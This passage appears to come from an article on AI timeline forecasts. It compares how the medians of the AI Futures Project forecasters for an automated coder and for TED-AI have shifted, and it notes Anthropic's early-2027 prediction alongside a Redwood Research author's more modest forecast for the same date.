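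In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and had the same evidence, but their medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart. If their November medians for TED-AI are close to the start of 2028, Kokotajlo's has moved by about three years since January and Lifland's by about seven. Even when their timelines were longest, both forecasters gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving within a decade, so their forecasts are informative, but the particular year is not reliable.

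A member of the AI Futures Project expects another year of evidence to narrow the uncertainty on average, "or else we're messing something up", but he thinks the uncertainty could easily widen if progress is slow.

Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 will be one of the next to resolve. The Redwood Research author who expects it to fail made a more modest forecast for the same date, that AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take one of a company's own research engineers a full working day. The author warns that such forecasts could take longer to judge if companies don't release their most powerful models quickly.
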